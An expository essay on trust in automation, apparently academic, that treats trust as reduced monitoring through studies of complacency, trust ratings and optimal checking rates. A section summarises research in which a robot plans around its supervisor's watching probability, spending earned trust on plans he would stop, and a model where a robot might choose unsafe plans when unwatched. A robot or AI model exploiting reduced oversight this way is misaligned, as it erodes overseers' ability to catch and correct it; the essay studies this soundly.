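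In 2016, Hergeth and colleagues had 35 people do a visually demanding task in a driving simulator while the car drove itself. People who reported more trust monitored the automation less often, and monitoring tended to fall as their trust rose during the session. This agrees with what Muir and Moray found in the plant, and it is better evidence than a correlation across people alone because it includes changes over time.

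The other task probably matters because it gives the driver a reason to look away from the road, and each glance back interrupts it. A driver with nothing else to do may watch the road because it is the most interesting thing in view, however much she trusts the car. Findings on trust and attention are also scarce, according to *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention*, which grew out of signs in earlier experiments that people with more trust look at the automation less.

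### Why ratings and behaviour come apart

A change in workload can make people's behaviour diverge from their trust ratings, even if their trust stays the same. An operator who has time for 30 checks an hour can make all 30 on one heater, but only ten on each of three heaters. Her monitoring rate per heater drops by two thirds, even if she trusts each heater as much as before.

People also rely on systems they don't trust when the alternative is worse. In pasteurisation experiments, participants sometimes switched to automatic control during faults because they could no longer manage by hand. In *When To Seek Help* (2024), participants supervised a robot, then rated their trust in it and, on an 11-point scale, their reliance on it. The best-fitting line gives a rough estimate of 3.27 for reliance at zero trust. Answers varied more at low trust, where people may have been unsure how much they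 had relied on the robot. Because participants rated their own reliance, the result shows only that people say they rely on a robot they don't trust.

Rules and instructions can change behaviour directly. The students using the Caskade aid had learned that a ship should normally pass behind the other one, which meant turning right. They followed 82 per cent of the aid's correct advice to turn right but only 61 per cent of its correct advice to turn left. A single trust rating can't account for this difference, because the same people were using the same aid. In an earlier version of the experiment, the aid did not consider the collision rules, and participants followed only 48 per cent of its advice to turn left. Pharmer and colleagues attribute the increase from 48 to 61 per cent to telling students that the aid now considered the rules, although the algorithm had also changed.

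The timing of a rating also matters. The students with Caskade rated their trust once, after the last problem, so the rating could not show how much they had trusted it at any particular turn. In a second experiment with 56 students, compliance fell from about 81 per cent on easy problems to 64 per cent on hard ones, where the aid made more mistakes, and an average over the session hides that drop. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* objects more generally that an occasional rating reduces trust to one number, although trust changes with time and context. A final rating may also result from behaviour, if a student who followed the advice and scored well concludes that the aid must be good.

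Finally, a trust questionnaire may measure whether people like the system. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports a strong correlation between trust and the usability ratings participants gave at the end of the experiment. A pleasant display could raise both scores without giving people a reason to check the system less. Scores that combine trust and distrust are even harder to interpret.

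Habit may have a similar effect on people who use generative AI for health information. In *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, people generally trusted accurate information more than inaccurate information. Those with greater learned dependency on AI reported more trust overall, but their ratings of accurate and inaccurate information differed less. A regular user's high rating may therefore mainly reflect habit, and it is weak evidence that they would notice an error. However, the experiment measured only trust in the answers, not whether people checked them.

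### Which measure is at fault?

Researchers who define trust as an attitude, as Lee and See do, can attribute a mismatch between ratings and behaviour to behaviour being an imperfect measure of trust. They would expect a weak correlation, because behaviour depends on workload, rules and self-confidence as well as on trust. Dekarske and colleagues warn that, without careful analysis of the situation, a measure of reliance may not measure trust. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to infer users' trust from their interactions with the assistant, but none of the several simple rules and trained models they used could accurately identify the moments when people reported high or low trust.

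A safety engineer could take the failure to infer trust from behaviour as a reason to doubt the ratings, which may measure something that has little effect on what people do. The failure counts against behaviour only if the ratings are the right standard. A patient suffers when the doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis, however much trust the doctor would have reported. If ratings don't predict who will accept bad advice or stop checking, improving the ratings will not prevent many accidents.

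Trust ratings predict any single decision poorly, but they can improve decisions if taken at the right moment. Srinivasan and Thomason used ratings to decide when an AI assistant should change its behaviour. When trust was below 5, the assistant gave reasons for its answer, which reduced under-reliance by 13 to 31 per cent in those moments. When trust was above 8, it gave reasons why it might be wrong, which reduced over-reliance by 10 to 23 per cent. Showing either kind of explanation all the time helped less. On science questions, a ten-second pause before the final decision also reduced over-reliance when trust was high.

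How useful a trust rating is depends on the decision it informs. A dairy manager choosing which of two operators should supervise the heater at night would learn little from comparing their trust scores, and more from how each has handled past faults. The scores are more useful for following one operator over time, since a sharp rise within a month is a reason to look into how often that operator checks the thermometer.

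## What does it mean to define trust as reduced monitoring?

A dairy manager could measure trust by counting how often an operator checks the thermometer, instead of using trust ratings. Some philosophers and computer scientists go further and include reduced checking in the definition of trust. Under their definition, an operator trusts the controller if she relies on it and has largely stopped checking it, but not if she relies on it while still reading the thermometer for every batch.

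### From less calculation to less checking

The sociologist Niklas Luhmann described trust as a way of reducing complexity. Nobody can work out every way that dealings with another person might go, so a trusting person plans as if the future were certain, while knowing that it isn't. In *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) interpret this as a rule of thumb that saves people the time and effort of calculating before every dealing whether to take the risk. This mainly saves thought, so defining trust as reduced monitoring requires the further premise that people monitor to get information for such calculations.

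In 2010 the philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo explicitly included supervision in her account of trust between software agents. *In AI We Trust Incrementally* (Ferrario, Loi and Viganò, 2019) explains that such an agent chooses partners by a trustworthiness value, which it computes from the results of their past work. Taddeo defined trustworthiness as a guarantee that the partner will act as expected "without any supervision". *Dual-Use and Trustworthy?* takes from her the definition of trust as a relation's property of "being advantageous for the trustor". The trusting agent benefits because it neither does the task nor spends resources on supervising it.

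Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, who also wrote about artificial agents, contrasted monitoring with what they called strict trust. They defined monitoring as an action "aimed at ascertaining whether another action has been successfully executed", or whether some state of the world holds. However, they regarded trust as a cognitive attitude made up of beliefs about the other agent, so in their theory an agent that stops checking because its sensor has broken has not begun to trust the other agent.

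Ferrario and colleagues define the most basic form of trust, "simple trust", without requiring a belief that the other party is trustworthy. A person has simple trust in someone if she is willing to rely on them and plans to do so without "control", by which they mean gathering or processing further information about the other's reliability. This is close to monitoring, and doesn't mean giving orders or taking over. A tourist has simple trust in a stranger if he follows the stranger's hand gestures to his hotel without sharing a language or having any opinion of the man's honesty. "Reflective trust" is the belief that the other party is trustworthy, meaning that there are objective reasons to rely on it without control. A person with both simple and reflective trust has "paradigmatic trust", which Ferrario and colleagues think is what most people mean by "trust".

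A person can believe that someone is trustworthy and still be unwilling to stop checking on them. Ferrario and colleagues imagine two co-workers whose countries have fought a war. From past work, each concludes that the other is trustworthy, but neither can overcome an instinctive suspicion, so both keep checking. Each therefore has reflective trust in the other but not simple trust.

Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2023), in *How much do you trust me?*, treat trust as a property of a relationship of reliance and relate its level to the cost of monitoring. Their mathematical tools include q-exponentials, a family of curves to which the ordinary exponential belongs. Suppose that trust is 1 when an operator spends no time on checks and falls as she spends more. If it falls exponentially, as e^(−*t*/10) where *t* is minutes of checking per shift, it is 0.37 at 10 minutes and 0.14 at 20. With another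 curve from the family, 1/(1 + *t*/10), it is 0.50 and 0.33. Both curves rank operators in the same order, but an operator who checks for 10 minutes has 2.7 times as much trust as one who checks for 20 on the first curve, and 1.5 times as much on the second. Minutes of checking can therefore show which operator trusts more, but how many times more depends on the choice of curve.

Perret and colleagues study agents that play a game repeatedly. They say an agent trusts its partner if it monitors the partner less after observing enough cooperation. This definition doesn't require the agent to have a belief or an attitude.

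These accounts disagree about whether an office worker trusts a translation program when she uses it to translate a contract just before a deadline and sends off the result unread. She has never used the program before and has no opinion of it. Taddeo would not call this trust, because the worker has not judged the program trustworthy, and Castelfranchi and Falcone would say she lacks the beliefs that trust requires. Ferrario and colleagues would call it simple trust, and they list time pressure among the causes of reliance without control. Perret and colleagues would find no trust, because the worker has not reduced her checks after observing a good record. Anyone who reports that people "trust" translation software, meaning that they monitor it less, has to say which of these accounts applies.

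### The definition, with its terms filled in

Ferrario and colleagues specify trust by five terms: the agent who relies, the agent relied on, the action, the goal it serves, and the context. They illustrate why the goal matters with the example of Diana, a data scientist who helped build an AI system for a company. She understands the system's structure and is willing to rely on its predictions without more tests. But she doesn't know the company's business well enough to judge whether the system will help it. She may rely on the system for that goal too, but only with simple trust. A count of Diana's checks is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which goal they concern.

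A behavioural measure also needs the cost of a check and a baseline rate, which is how often the same agent would check a partner with no history. An agent that relies on a partner for a given task then has behavioural trust in that partner to the extent that it checks less than this baseline, with stakes and costs held constant. As a number, this is

reduction in monitoring = 1 − (current rate / baseline rate)

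Suppose the dairy operator would check 40 of 100 batches with an unfamiliar controller, and after a good month checks 10. The reduction is 1 − 10/40 = 0.75. If the controller then spoils some milk and she starts to check 60, the reduction is −0.5, so she is checking it more closely than she would an unfamiliar one. This gives distrust a behavioural meaning close to the one in Ferrario and colleagues' example of a manager who will rely on a young colleague only with a significant amount of control.

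The definition has to include the effort of checking because that effort alone can change how often the operator checks. If the dairy moves the thermometer to the far end of the building, she may check only 10 batches in 100 with any controller, new or old. Her baseline then falls to 10, so by this definition she shows no reduction in monitoring, although she checks as rarely as someone who trusts the controller. To find the new baseline, a researcher would have to observe her working with an unfamiliar controller after the move.

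Measuring against a baseline also leaves out part of what people ordinarily mean by trust. Suppose one operator drops from 80 checks in 100 to 20, and another drops from 20 to 5. Both score 0.75, though the first still checks four times as often as the second. The score reflects what they have learned about this controller, but not the lasting differences between people that Hoff and Bashir called dispositional trust. An operator who never checks any machine has a baseline of zero, so her score is undefined, yet she may trust more than anyone else in the plant under the definition of simple trust, which depends only on whether she plans to rely without checks.

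### A robot that plans around its supervisor

Zahedi, Verma and colleagues (2021), in *Trust-Aware Planning*, model a person who supervises a robot. They define trust as a psychological state that includes the intention to accept vulnerability. In their account, a supervisor can accept vulnerability by not watching the robot, or by watching it do something unexpected without stopping it. They therefore assume that the supervisor monitors and intervenes less often as trust rises.

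The robot and the supervisor have different ideas of the task. On a Mars mission, for example, a rover may be able to carry several samples at once, but its supervisor may not know this. The rover can follow a longer plan that the supervisor will understand, called the explicable plan, or the most efficient plan, which will look wrong to him. A compromise between the two is also possible, but Zahedi and colleagues did not test it.

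The supervisor's trust moves between a few levels. At level *i*, he watches with probability ω(*i*). If the robot follows the explicable plan, trust rises one level, unless it is already at the top. With any other plan, below the top level,

- trust rises with probability 1 − ω(*i*), because he didn't watch and learns only that the robot reached its goal;
- trust stays the same with probability ω(*i*) × *P*;
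- trust falls with probability ω(*i*) × (1 − *P*).

*P* is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher the closer the plan is to what the supervisor expected. In the tests it was 0 for the cheapest plan, so he lost trust whenever he saw that plan. In the Mars example, a supervisor at the second of four trust levels watched 74 per cent of the time, so the cheapest plan would lower his trust with probability 0.74 and raise it with probability 0.26. At the top level he watched only 24 per cent of the time, so the same plan left his trust unchanged in 76 per cent of cases.

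The robot's expected cost for each task averages over whether he watches:

expected cost = (1 − ω(*i*)) × cost of the whole plan + ω(*i*) × cost under monitoring

The cost under monitoring includes the cost of the part of the plan that the robot completes before the human stops it, plus a penalty for missing the goal. The best policy for the rover was to follow explicable plans at the three lower trust levels and the lowest-cost plan at the top level. Starting from the lowest level, this policy had an expected long-run cost of 179, compared with 416 for always following explicable plans. Its cost is lower because the robot uses up trust that it has earned by behaving predictably.

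Zahedi and colleagues assume that the robot is right about the task, so a supervisor who stops watching comes to no harm. They note that a designer who isn't sure of this could add a large penalty for unobserved failures, to stop the robot from building up more trust than it deserves. The concern is more serious in an earlier game-theoretic model, *Inference of Human's Observation Strategy for Monitoring Robot's Behavior* (2019), where the robot may prefer an unsafe plan. The supervisor looks for a "trust boundary", a monitoring strategy that takes as little effort as possible while still making safe plans the robot's best choice. Suppose an unsafe plan gains the robot 1 point if nobody watches and loses it 9 if somebody does. If she watches more than one time in ten, the robot loses on average by being unsafe. She can therefore leave it unwatched almost 90 per cent of the time, even if she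 expects that it would choose the unsafe plan if she stopped monitoring.

To test the trust-aware policy, Zahedi and colleagues recruited 79 people, mostly engineering and computer science students, to supervise a simulated robot for ten rounds. In each round, participants either watched the robot or labelled images for an extra 100 points. They earned 100 points if the robot succeeded, lost 200 if it failed while they were labelling, and earned 50 if they watched and stopped a faulty plan. If the 200-point loss replaced all other points for the round, a participant who wanted only points should have watched whenever she thought the robot had less than about a 71 per cent chance of success.

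After each round, participants answered four questions from Muir about how predictable and dependable the robot was and how much faith and trust they had in it. By the last round, average trust on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.74 with the trust-aware policy, 0.55 when the robot chose between the two plans at random, and 0.39 when it always chose the lowest-cost plan. The total cost, which adds the robot's costs to the participant's monitoring time, was lower with the trust-aware policy than when the robot used only explicable plans.

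These results support the policy more than they support the assumption about monitoring, because a total that includes the robot's own costs doesn't show how far monitoring fell as a given person's trust rose. Zahedi and colleagues also excluded everyone who had watched in three rounds or fewer, because they would have seen too little of the robot's behaviour. The exclusion makes sense for a study of how behaviour affects trust ratings, but it removes the people who would count as most trusting if trust were measured by monitoring. The trust-aware and random groups began with 44 participants, and the degrees of freedom in their comparison imply that 29 remained, probably because of this exclusion.

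The rules of the game also ensured that participants who distrusted the robot would monitor it. A participant who expected the robot to fail earned more by watching and stopping it than by labelling images. If she could have dismissed the robot and done its job herself, she would have had no reason to watch it, but the rules did not allow this.

### Use and checking

Outside such experiments, people can usually reject a system, and those who do often stop checking it. Suppose four radiologists each see 100 scans a month and can use or ignore a diagnostic aid, which produces a reading for every scan either way. A radiologist checks the aid by studying a scan carefully and comparing her conclusion with the aid's.

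| Radiologist | Scans on which she uses the aid | Readings she checks | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 100 | 60 | She depends on the aid under supervision, because she is new to it or distrusts it |
| Beth | 100 | 2 | She trusts it, if she would check an unfamiliar aid more often |
| Carla | 0 | 60 | She doesn't depend on it yet but is testing it |
| Dina | 0 | 2 | She has written it off |

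Monitoring rate alone doesn't distinguish Beth from Dina, and use alone doesn't distinguish Anna from Beth, so a researcher needs both measures, as at the dairy. In Perret and colleagues' games, too, a low rate of checking doesn't by itself identify trust, because a player who always cooperates and one who never cooperates both go without checking.

People who reject a system's output without checking it also can't find out that the system has improved. Suppose the aid is wrong on 20 per cent of scans, and an update reduces this to 5 per cent. With 60 checks a month, Carla would find about 12 errors before the update and about 3 after it, so she will notice the change. Dina checks two readings a month, so her chance of seeing no errors is 64 per cent (0.8²) before the update and 90 per cent (0.95²) after it. She therefore learns very little from a month without errors, and she would learn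 nothing if she checked nothing.

Unjustified rejection of the aid can last much longer than unjustified trust in it, because rejection doesn't produce evidence of the mistake. If the aid gets worse and Beth doesn't check it, some missed tumours will show up in later tests, though patients will have been terribly harmed by then. But when Dina misses a tumour that the aid would have found, nothing prompts her to look up the aid's reading.

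The hospital could correct this with little effort by asking Dina to compare ten readings a month. The chance that all ten are correct is about 11 per cent with the old version and 60 per cent with the new one, so a single month without errors would be reasonably strong evidence of improvement. Dina could get this evidence without depending on the aid.

### What the definition makes possible

Perret and colleagues object that much of the earlier work in game theory equated trust with cooperation, as in the Trust Game, although trust is only one cause of cooperation. Defining trust as reduced monitoring lets researchers observe trust and cooperation separately. A buyer who pays a seller promptly but inspects every parcel for fakes is cooperating without trust. A seller who cheats every buyer doesn't need to know whether the buyers are honest, so he checks nothing, but he neither cooperates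 nor trusts.

The definition also separates trust from adoption. A hospital may order its radiologists to act on every warning from an aid but let them decide how carefully to re-examine the scans. If one radiologist rechecks every flagged scan and another has stopped doing so, the difference is some evidence that they trust the aid to different degrees, which their identical compliance can't show. This works only if the hospital hasn't also fixed the number of checks.

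For Perret and colleagues, another advantage of this definition is that researchers can apply it without access to an agent's internal states. Researchers can't read a belief or attitude directly from a person, or in interpretable form from a large language model, but they can record whether one software agent tested another's code before using it. The same measure applies to a human programmer and an AI agent in the same job, whereas comparing their answers to a trust questionnaire requires assuming that the answers mean the same thing for both.

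If trust is defined as reduced monitoring, researchers can't tell from the measure alone why an agent monitors less. An agent may skip the tests because its partner has a good record or because a developer instructed it to save computing time. This matters little in the simulations, where each agent's strategy is known. With real agents, a researcher has to vary the partner's record and see whether the agent changes how much it checks.

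### Is it only reliance?

Several philosophers deny that anyone can trust a machine, however little they check it. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, accepts that people can have confidence in an AI system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to what it does. But he argues that trust also involves the possibility of betrayal and a view about the other party's motives. Someone whose lift breaks down or whose dog tears up the couch may be disappointed but has not been betrayed. Some theories of trust require the trusted party to have goodwill towards the person who trusts it, and others require a commitment that it can be blamed for breaking. Ryan thinks AI lacks the feelings needed for goodwill and the moral responsibility needed for blame. Theories that treat trust as a rational prediction apply to AI, but Ryan thinks they describe reliance rather than trust.

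Hatherley, in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, supports the same conclusion with two cases. A burglar has watched a house for a month and relies on its owner to leave at nine on Monday. A man in chronic pain relies on the doctor who has supported him for 15 years. Both expect someone to act in a certain way, but it seems wrong to say that the burglar trusts the homeowner. Hatherley attributes the difference to the doctor's motives and obligations. Since AI systems have no motives and can't bear obligations, saying we trust one is like saying we trust the sun to rise.

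A burglar can be an awkward case for any definition of trust based on monitoring. Suppose he is so sure of a homeowner's habits that he breaks in without checking whether she has left. He is relying on her to achieve his goal, and he is monitoring her less, so by the definition he trusts her to leave the house. Defenders of the definition can consistently accept this, but they are then using "trust" more broadly than people ordinarily do.

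In *Trust does not need to be human* (2020), Ferrario, Loi and Viganò reply to Hatherley that he assumes from the start that trust must be the same as trust between people. They hold that a doctor trusts a medical AI if she relies on it and seldom checks the features that make it trustworthy. Trust in this sense is narrower than reliance, since a doctor who uses the system but verifies every result relies on it without trusting it. It also doesn't require the system to have any uniquely human traits. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute adds that such trust is warranted when the doctor forgoes monitoring because she justifiably believes the system is trustworthy.

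The reply answers the objection that trust in this sense is *mere* reliance. Taddeo and colleagues apply the same distinction between trust and reliance to AI used for cybersecurity. According to *Dual-Use and Trustworthy?*, they argue that organisations should not trust such AI, because it is itself open to attack, but may rely on it with "some form of control" over how it carries out its task. A security team can follow that advice without deciding whether software has motives.

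Much of the remaining dispute is about words. Ferrario and colleagues don't claim that AI has goodwill, and Ryan and Hatherley can accept that doctors check some systems less than others. If everyone said "reliance with little monitoring" instead of "trust", the measurements would stay the same. *Trust in Medical AI* addresses the dispute by giving trust between humans and trust in AI separate names, with reliance and vulnerability common to both. In *Medical AI*, Mainz (2023) compares the complaint that medical AI isn't trustworthy to criticising a vintage sports car for not loving its owner back. He argues that we mostly care about whether the system is accurate and consistent.

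Mainz also disputes that trust creates obligations between people. He imagines a patient who will die without a blood transfusion from his daughter. The patient refuses it on religious grounds and trusts his doctor not to tell his wife that it was possible. Mainz finds it implausible that this trust alone gives the doctor a moral duty to stay silent. If he is right, trusting a doctor differs less from relying on a machine than Hatherley believes, though the doctor still has motives and can be blamed. *Beyond the algorithm* describes an account by Simion and Kelp in which an AI system also has something like obligations, which come from its functions. The system is trustworthy if it is strongly disposed to fulfil them. Goodwill can strengthen its trustworthiness but isn't necessary.

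Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone used different words. Ryan fears that calling AI trustworthy moves responsibility away from the companies that build and use it. Researchers could test this by describing the same accident to people, calling the system either "trustworthy" or "reliable", and asking whom they blame. Hatherley worries that patients will lose something valuable if their doctors must defer to machines, and that loss would not depend on whether anyone called the new relationship trust.

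Motives also affect how much checking is wise. A reliable milk controller works the same way whether or not anyone reads the thermometer, but a person may not. Ryan discusses a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on him while the threat lasts, but he may behave badly as soon as nobody is watching. If they stop checking because he has behaved well for a year, the monitoring measure records a rise in trust, and the lack of checks removes his reason to behave well.

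## How much monitoring is the right amount?

An operator who checks her controller less than she used to may be saving effort sensibly or taking a foolish risk. Her monitoring rate may fall by the same amount in both cases, so telling them apart requires working out how often she ought to check. Much of the research on complacency skipped this step. Researchers counted the failures people missed and concluded that those who missed many were complacent.

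### Missing a failure and missing a check

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 to treating missed signals as evidence of complacency, and Moray did so again in 2003. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (Bagheri and Jamieson, 2004) summarises their argument that even optimal behaviour can result in missed signals. A person who has several displays to watch and can look at only one at a time will sometimes be looking at the wrong one. To show that this person was complacent, a researcher has to establish how often an ideal observer would have checked, and then show that the person checked less often.

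Moray distinguished three kinds of monitoring by comparison with this ideal:

- Complacent monitoring is checking less often than the optimal observer would.
- Sceptical monitoring is checking more often.
- Eutactic monitoring is checking at the optimal rate. (Some papers spell it "eutectic", which is a term from metallurgy.)

The coding manual of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System instead defines complacency as a state of mind, self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance, based on an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". An anxious operator who checks too rarely is complacent in Moray's sense but hardly self-satisfied. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) is closer to Moray, defining complacency as "sub-optimal monitoring of automation performance", although read literally this also includes checking too much.

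All three of Moray's terms describe monitoring. Bagheri and Jamieson don't use them to define overtrust or undertrust, but anyone who already defines trust as reduced monitoring could easily do so. Among people who use a system, overtrust would then be a monitoring rate below the optimum, and undertrust a rate above it. These definitions apply only to users, so they exclude people such as the radiologist who rarely checks her diagnostic aid because she has decided it is useless.

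Defined this way, a person's trust and the trust a system deserves have the same unit, unlike questionnaire ratings and reliability percentages. The dairy operator's checks fell from her baseline of 40 batches in 100 to 10, a reduction of 75 per cent. If the optimum is 4 checks, the controller deserves a reduction of 90 per cent, so she undertrusts it. If the optimum is 20, it deserves a reduction of 50 per cent, so she overtrusts it. Whether 10 checks show undertrust or overtrust therefore depends on the optimum.

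### When to check a single output

Two simplified cases with invented numbers illustrate how to calculate an optimum. In the first, a user receives separate outputs, such as translated letters, and decides whether to check each one. Let *p* be the probability that an output is wrong, *d* the probability that a check finds the error, *L* the loss if nobody finds it, and *c* the cost of a check. A check saves *p* × *d* × *L* on average, so it is worth making when

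*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose checking a letter costs 1 dollar and catches 90 per cent of errors, and each error that gets through costs 100 dollars. If 2 per cent of letters contain an error, a check saves 0.02 × 0.9 × 100 = 1.80 dollars on average, so the user should check. If 1 per cent do, a check saves 0.90 dollars, which is less than it costs, so she should not. The break-even error rate is about 1.1 per cent.

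Over 1,000 letters at the lower error rate, a user who checks nothing misses all ten errors and loses 1,000 dollars. A user who checks everything spends 1,000 dollars on checks and still misses one error, for a total of 1,100 dollars. The first user is eutactic and the second is sceptical, even though the first has a detection rate of zero.

If all the letters look alike, the best monitoring rate is either 100 per cent or zero. Rates in between make sense when the user can tell risky outputs from safe ones, or needs to check some outputs to estimate the error rate. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 letters contain legal terms and 5.5 per cent of these are wrong, compared with 0.5 per cent of the rest. Checking only the legal letters costs 605 dollars in all: 100 for the checks, 55 for legal errors that the checks miss and 450 for errors in the other letters. Checking 100 letters at random gives the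 same monitoring rate but costs 1,010 dollars in all. The optimal amount of monitoring therefore has to be defined by which outputs are checked as well as how many.

### How long to leave a process alone

In the second case, a process runs continuously and a fault causes losses until somebody notices it. Suppose the dairy's heater springs a steam leak about once in 200 hours, so the failure rate *f* is 0.005 per hour. A leak wastes *L* = 4 dollars of steam an hour. A check costs *c* = 1 dollar of the operator's time and always finds a leak if there is one.

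If she checks every *T* hours, her checks cost *c*/*T* dollars an hour. A leak is equally likely to start at any moment between two checks, so on average it lasts *T*/2 hours before she finds it and wastes *L* × *T*/2 dollars. Multiplying by the failure rate gives the loss per hour, and the total is

hourly cost = *c*/*T* + *f* × *L* × *T*/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest when a slightly longer interval would save exactly as much on checks as it adds in lost steam, which happens when *c*/*T*² = *fL*/2. Solving for *T* gives

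*T* = √(2*c* / (*fL*))

For the heater, that is √(2 / 0.02) = 10 hours.

| Hours between checks | Cost of checks per hour | Cost of lost steam per hour | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 40 | 0.025 | 0.40 | 0.425 |

An operator who checks every 2 hours undertrusts the heater by this standard, and one who checks every 40 hours overtrusts it. With these numbers, undertrust costs the dairy more than overtrust. Researchers who write about complacency rarely count the cost of unnecessary checks, because those checks don't cause accidents.

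Checking moderately more or less often than the optimum does little harm. Checking every 5 hours or every 20 hours costs 0.25 dollars an hour, a quarter more than the best schedule, even though the first schedule requires four times as many checks as the second. If a researcher finds that an operator's checking rate is off by a factor of two, the error is probably not worth correcting.

Because of the square root, the best interval between checks also grows more slowly than the average time between failures. If better seals make leaks four times rarer, the best interval only doubles, to 20 hours. An operator who assumes that a heater four times as reliable needs a quarter of the checks will wait 40 hours between them, and so overtrust the heater.

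The formula assumes that two leaks seldom start between checks and that checking the heater doesn't change how often it leaks. The second assumption fails for partners who behave worse when nobody checks them.

An operator who monitors optimally could still do very badly in an experiment that scored detection. If she checks every 10 hours, she finds only one leak in ten within an hour of its start, so a researcher who allowed her an hour to respond would record that she missed 90 per cent of them.

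### Ten seconds to notice a gauge

Participants in the most influential experiments on complacency had much less time. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people work on a simple flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while a computer monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. For some participants, the computer caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low, while for others the share switched between those two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants for whom the share was constant were substantially worse than the others at detecting the malfunctions that the computer missed.

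Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, give more detail on what appears to be the first of these experiments, with 24 adults. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. The computer corrected 14 of them (87.5 per cent) at high reliability and 9 (56.25 per cent) at low reliability, which left two or seven for the participant. If the participant did not press the right key within ten seconds, the gauge reset itself. In the group with variable reliability, detection exceeded 80 per cent after the fourth block, while in the constant group it stayed low. When the computer stopped correcting malfunctions altogether for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but did not catch up with the variable group.

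The researchers had predicted the difference from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment. People form an attitude to a device when they first encounter it, and that attitude becomes fixed if the device behaves the same way every time. On this account, the constant group decided early that the automation was good enough and stopped paying attention, while the variable group had to keep an open mind. Among people with constant automation, those with the high level did no worse than those with the low level, which surprised the researchers but fits the account fairly well.

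It is less clear that anyone looked at the gauges too little. After training, the experimenters told participants that the computer would handle the monitoring and that they should focus on steering and fuel. Participants still had to supervise the computer because it was not completely reliable, but someone who followed these instructions had good reason to look at the gauges less. Everyone received the same instructions, so they can't explain the difference between the groups, but they do affect how many malfunctions an optimal participant would have missed.

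Detection rates can also mislead when the number of failures differs, because a participant with a lower detection rate may miss fewer malfunctions. A participant who noticed half of the more reliable automation's failures missed one malfunction per block, while one who noticed 80 per cent of the less reliable automation's failures missed 1.4.

In the 1993 paper, the effect disappeared when monitoring was the only task. People then detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability was constant. We would expect this if people weigh the benefit of checking the gauges against the time it takes from other tasks, since here they had no other tasks. But we would also expect it if monitoring depends on attitudes, since even a person who thinks highly of the computer may as well watch it when she has no other work. The result shows that competing tasks are part of the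 cause, but it doesn't show whether people with competing tasks divided their attention badly.

### Where an ideal participant would look

Bagheri and Jamieson tried to settle that question. They repeated the experiment with 24 people while a camera-based tracker recorded their eye movements, and then built a model of how an ideal participant would divide their attention. They treated the three tasks as equally important and assumed that each look takes one second. If *x*, *y* and *z* are looks per second at the gauges, the steering display and the fuel display, then *x* + *y* + *z* can't exceed 1.

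Each task has an error score between 0 and 1. For the gauges, it is the share of the computer's failures that the participant misses. For steering and fuel, it is the share of time that the aircraft or the fuel level is outside its limits. To estimate how each score falls as people look more often, the researchers had people look at one display at a pace set by a metronome and measured their performance. They then calculated which division of attention minimised the sum of the three scores. An ideal participant would look at the gauges every 4.3 seconds, the steering display every 1.5 seconds and the fuel display every 8.5 seconds. These figures were practically the same for both levels of reliability.

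Participants whose automation was constantly reliable looked at the gauges significantly less than the others did, and their monitoring was significantly more costly than the optimum. This is evidence of complacency by Moray's definition, and Bagheri and Jamieson acknowledge that this interpretation is possible. They reject it because complacency is supposed to grow with long exposure to reliable automation, and here it seemed to shrink. The cost of the group's monitoring rose over the first three blocks and then fell, and by the eighth block it was similar to that of the other groups and approaching the optimum.

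This argument replaces one definition of complacency with another. If complacency means checking less than the optimum, the group was complacent early on, whatever happened later. If it is instead a state that builds up over time, the improvement is evidence against it, but then comparing the group with the optimum can't settle whether it was complacent. The improvement is uncertain too, because the change in overall cost across blocks was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.09). The data fit the explanation that people started with too few looks and learned to look more often at least as well as the explanation that reliable automation lulled them.

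The group's detection rate remained significantly worse even after it had begun looking more often. Each block had only two failures, so chance could explain some of this, as could people looking without taking anything in. Either way, how often people looked and how many failures they detected support different conclusions about the same people.

In the replication, participants with constantly unreliable automation detected more failures than those with constantly reliable automation, whereas Parasuraman and colleagues had found no significant difference. Perhaps the number of failures people encounter matters more than whether reliability varies. A participant who looks at the gauges every 4.3 seconds looks about 140 times in a block. She finds a failure roughly once in 20 looks with unreliable automation and once in 70 with reliable automation. Bagheri and Jamieson suggest that finding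 a failure rewards a person for looking, so people with reliable automation have less encouragement to keep looking.

Their most surprising result, that reliability makes no difference to the optimum, comes from how their model penalises missed failures. Missing both of two failures carries the same penalty as missing all seven of seven, so each failure of the reliable automation counts three and a half times as much as each failure of the less reliable automation. If every missed malfunction carried the same penalty, an ideal participant would look less often at gauges that failed less often, as the dairy operator should with a better heater. Part of the gap between the reliable group and the optimum would then disappear. The model's weights are reasonable for an experimenter who told participants to treat the tasks as equal, but they are harder to defend in a cockpit, where a pilot cares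 how many malfunctions go uncorrected.

Bagheri and Jamieson also caution that nobody could achieve their optimum, because people have to look away from the screen to use the keyboard. In three of the four groups, the overall division of attention was significantly worse than ideal, partly because people in every group looked at the fuel display too much and the steering display too little. A high total cost therefore doesn't show complacency on its own, since it can also come from being complacent about one display and sceptical about another.

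### Bad decisions and bad information

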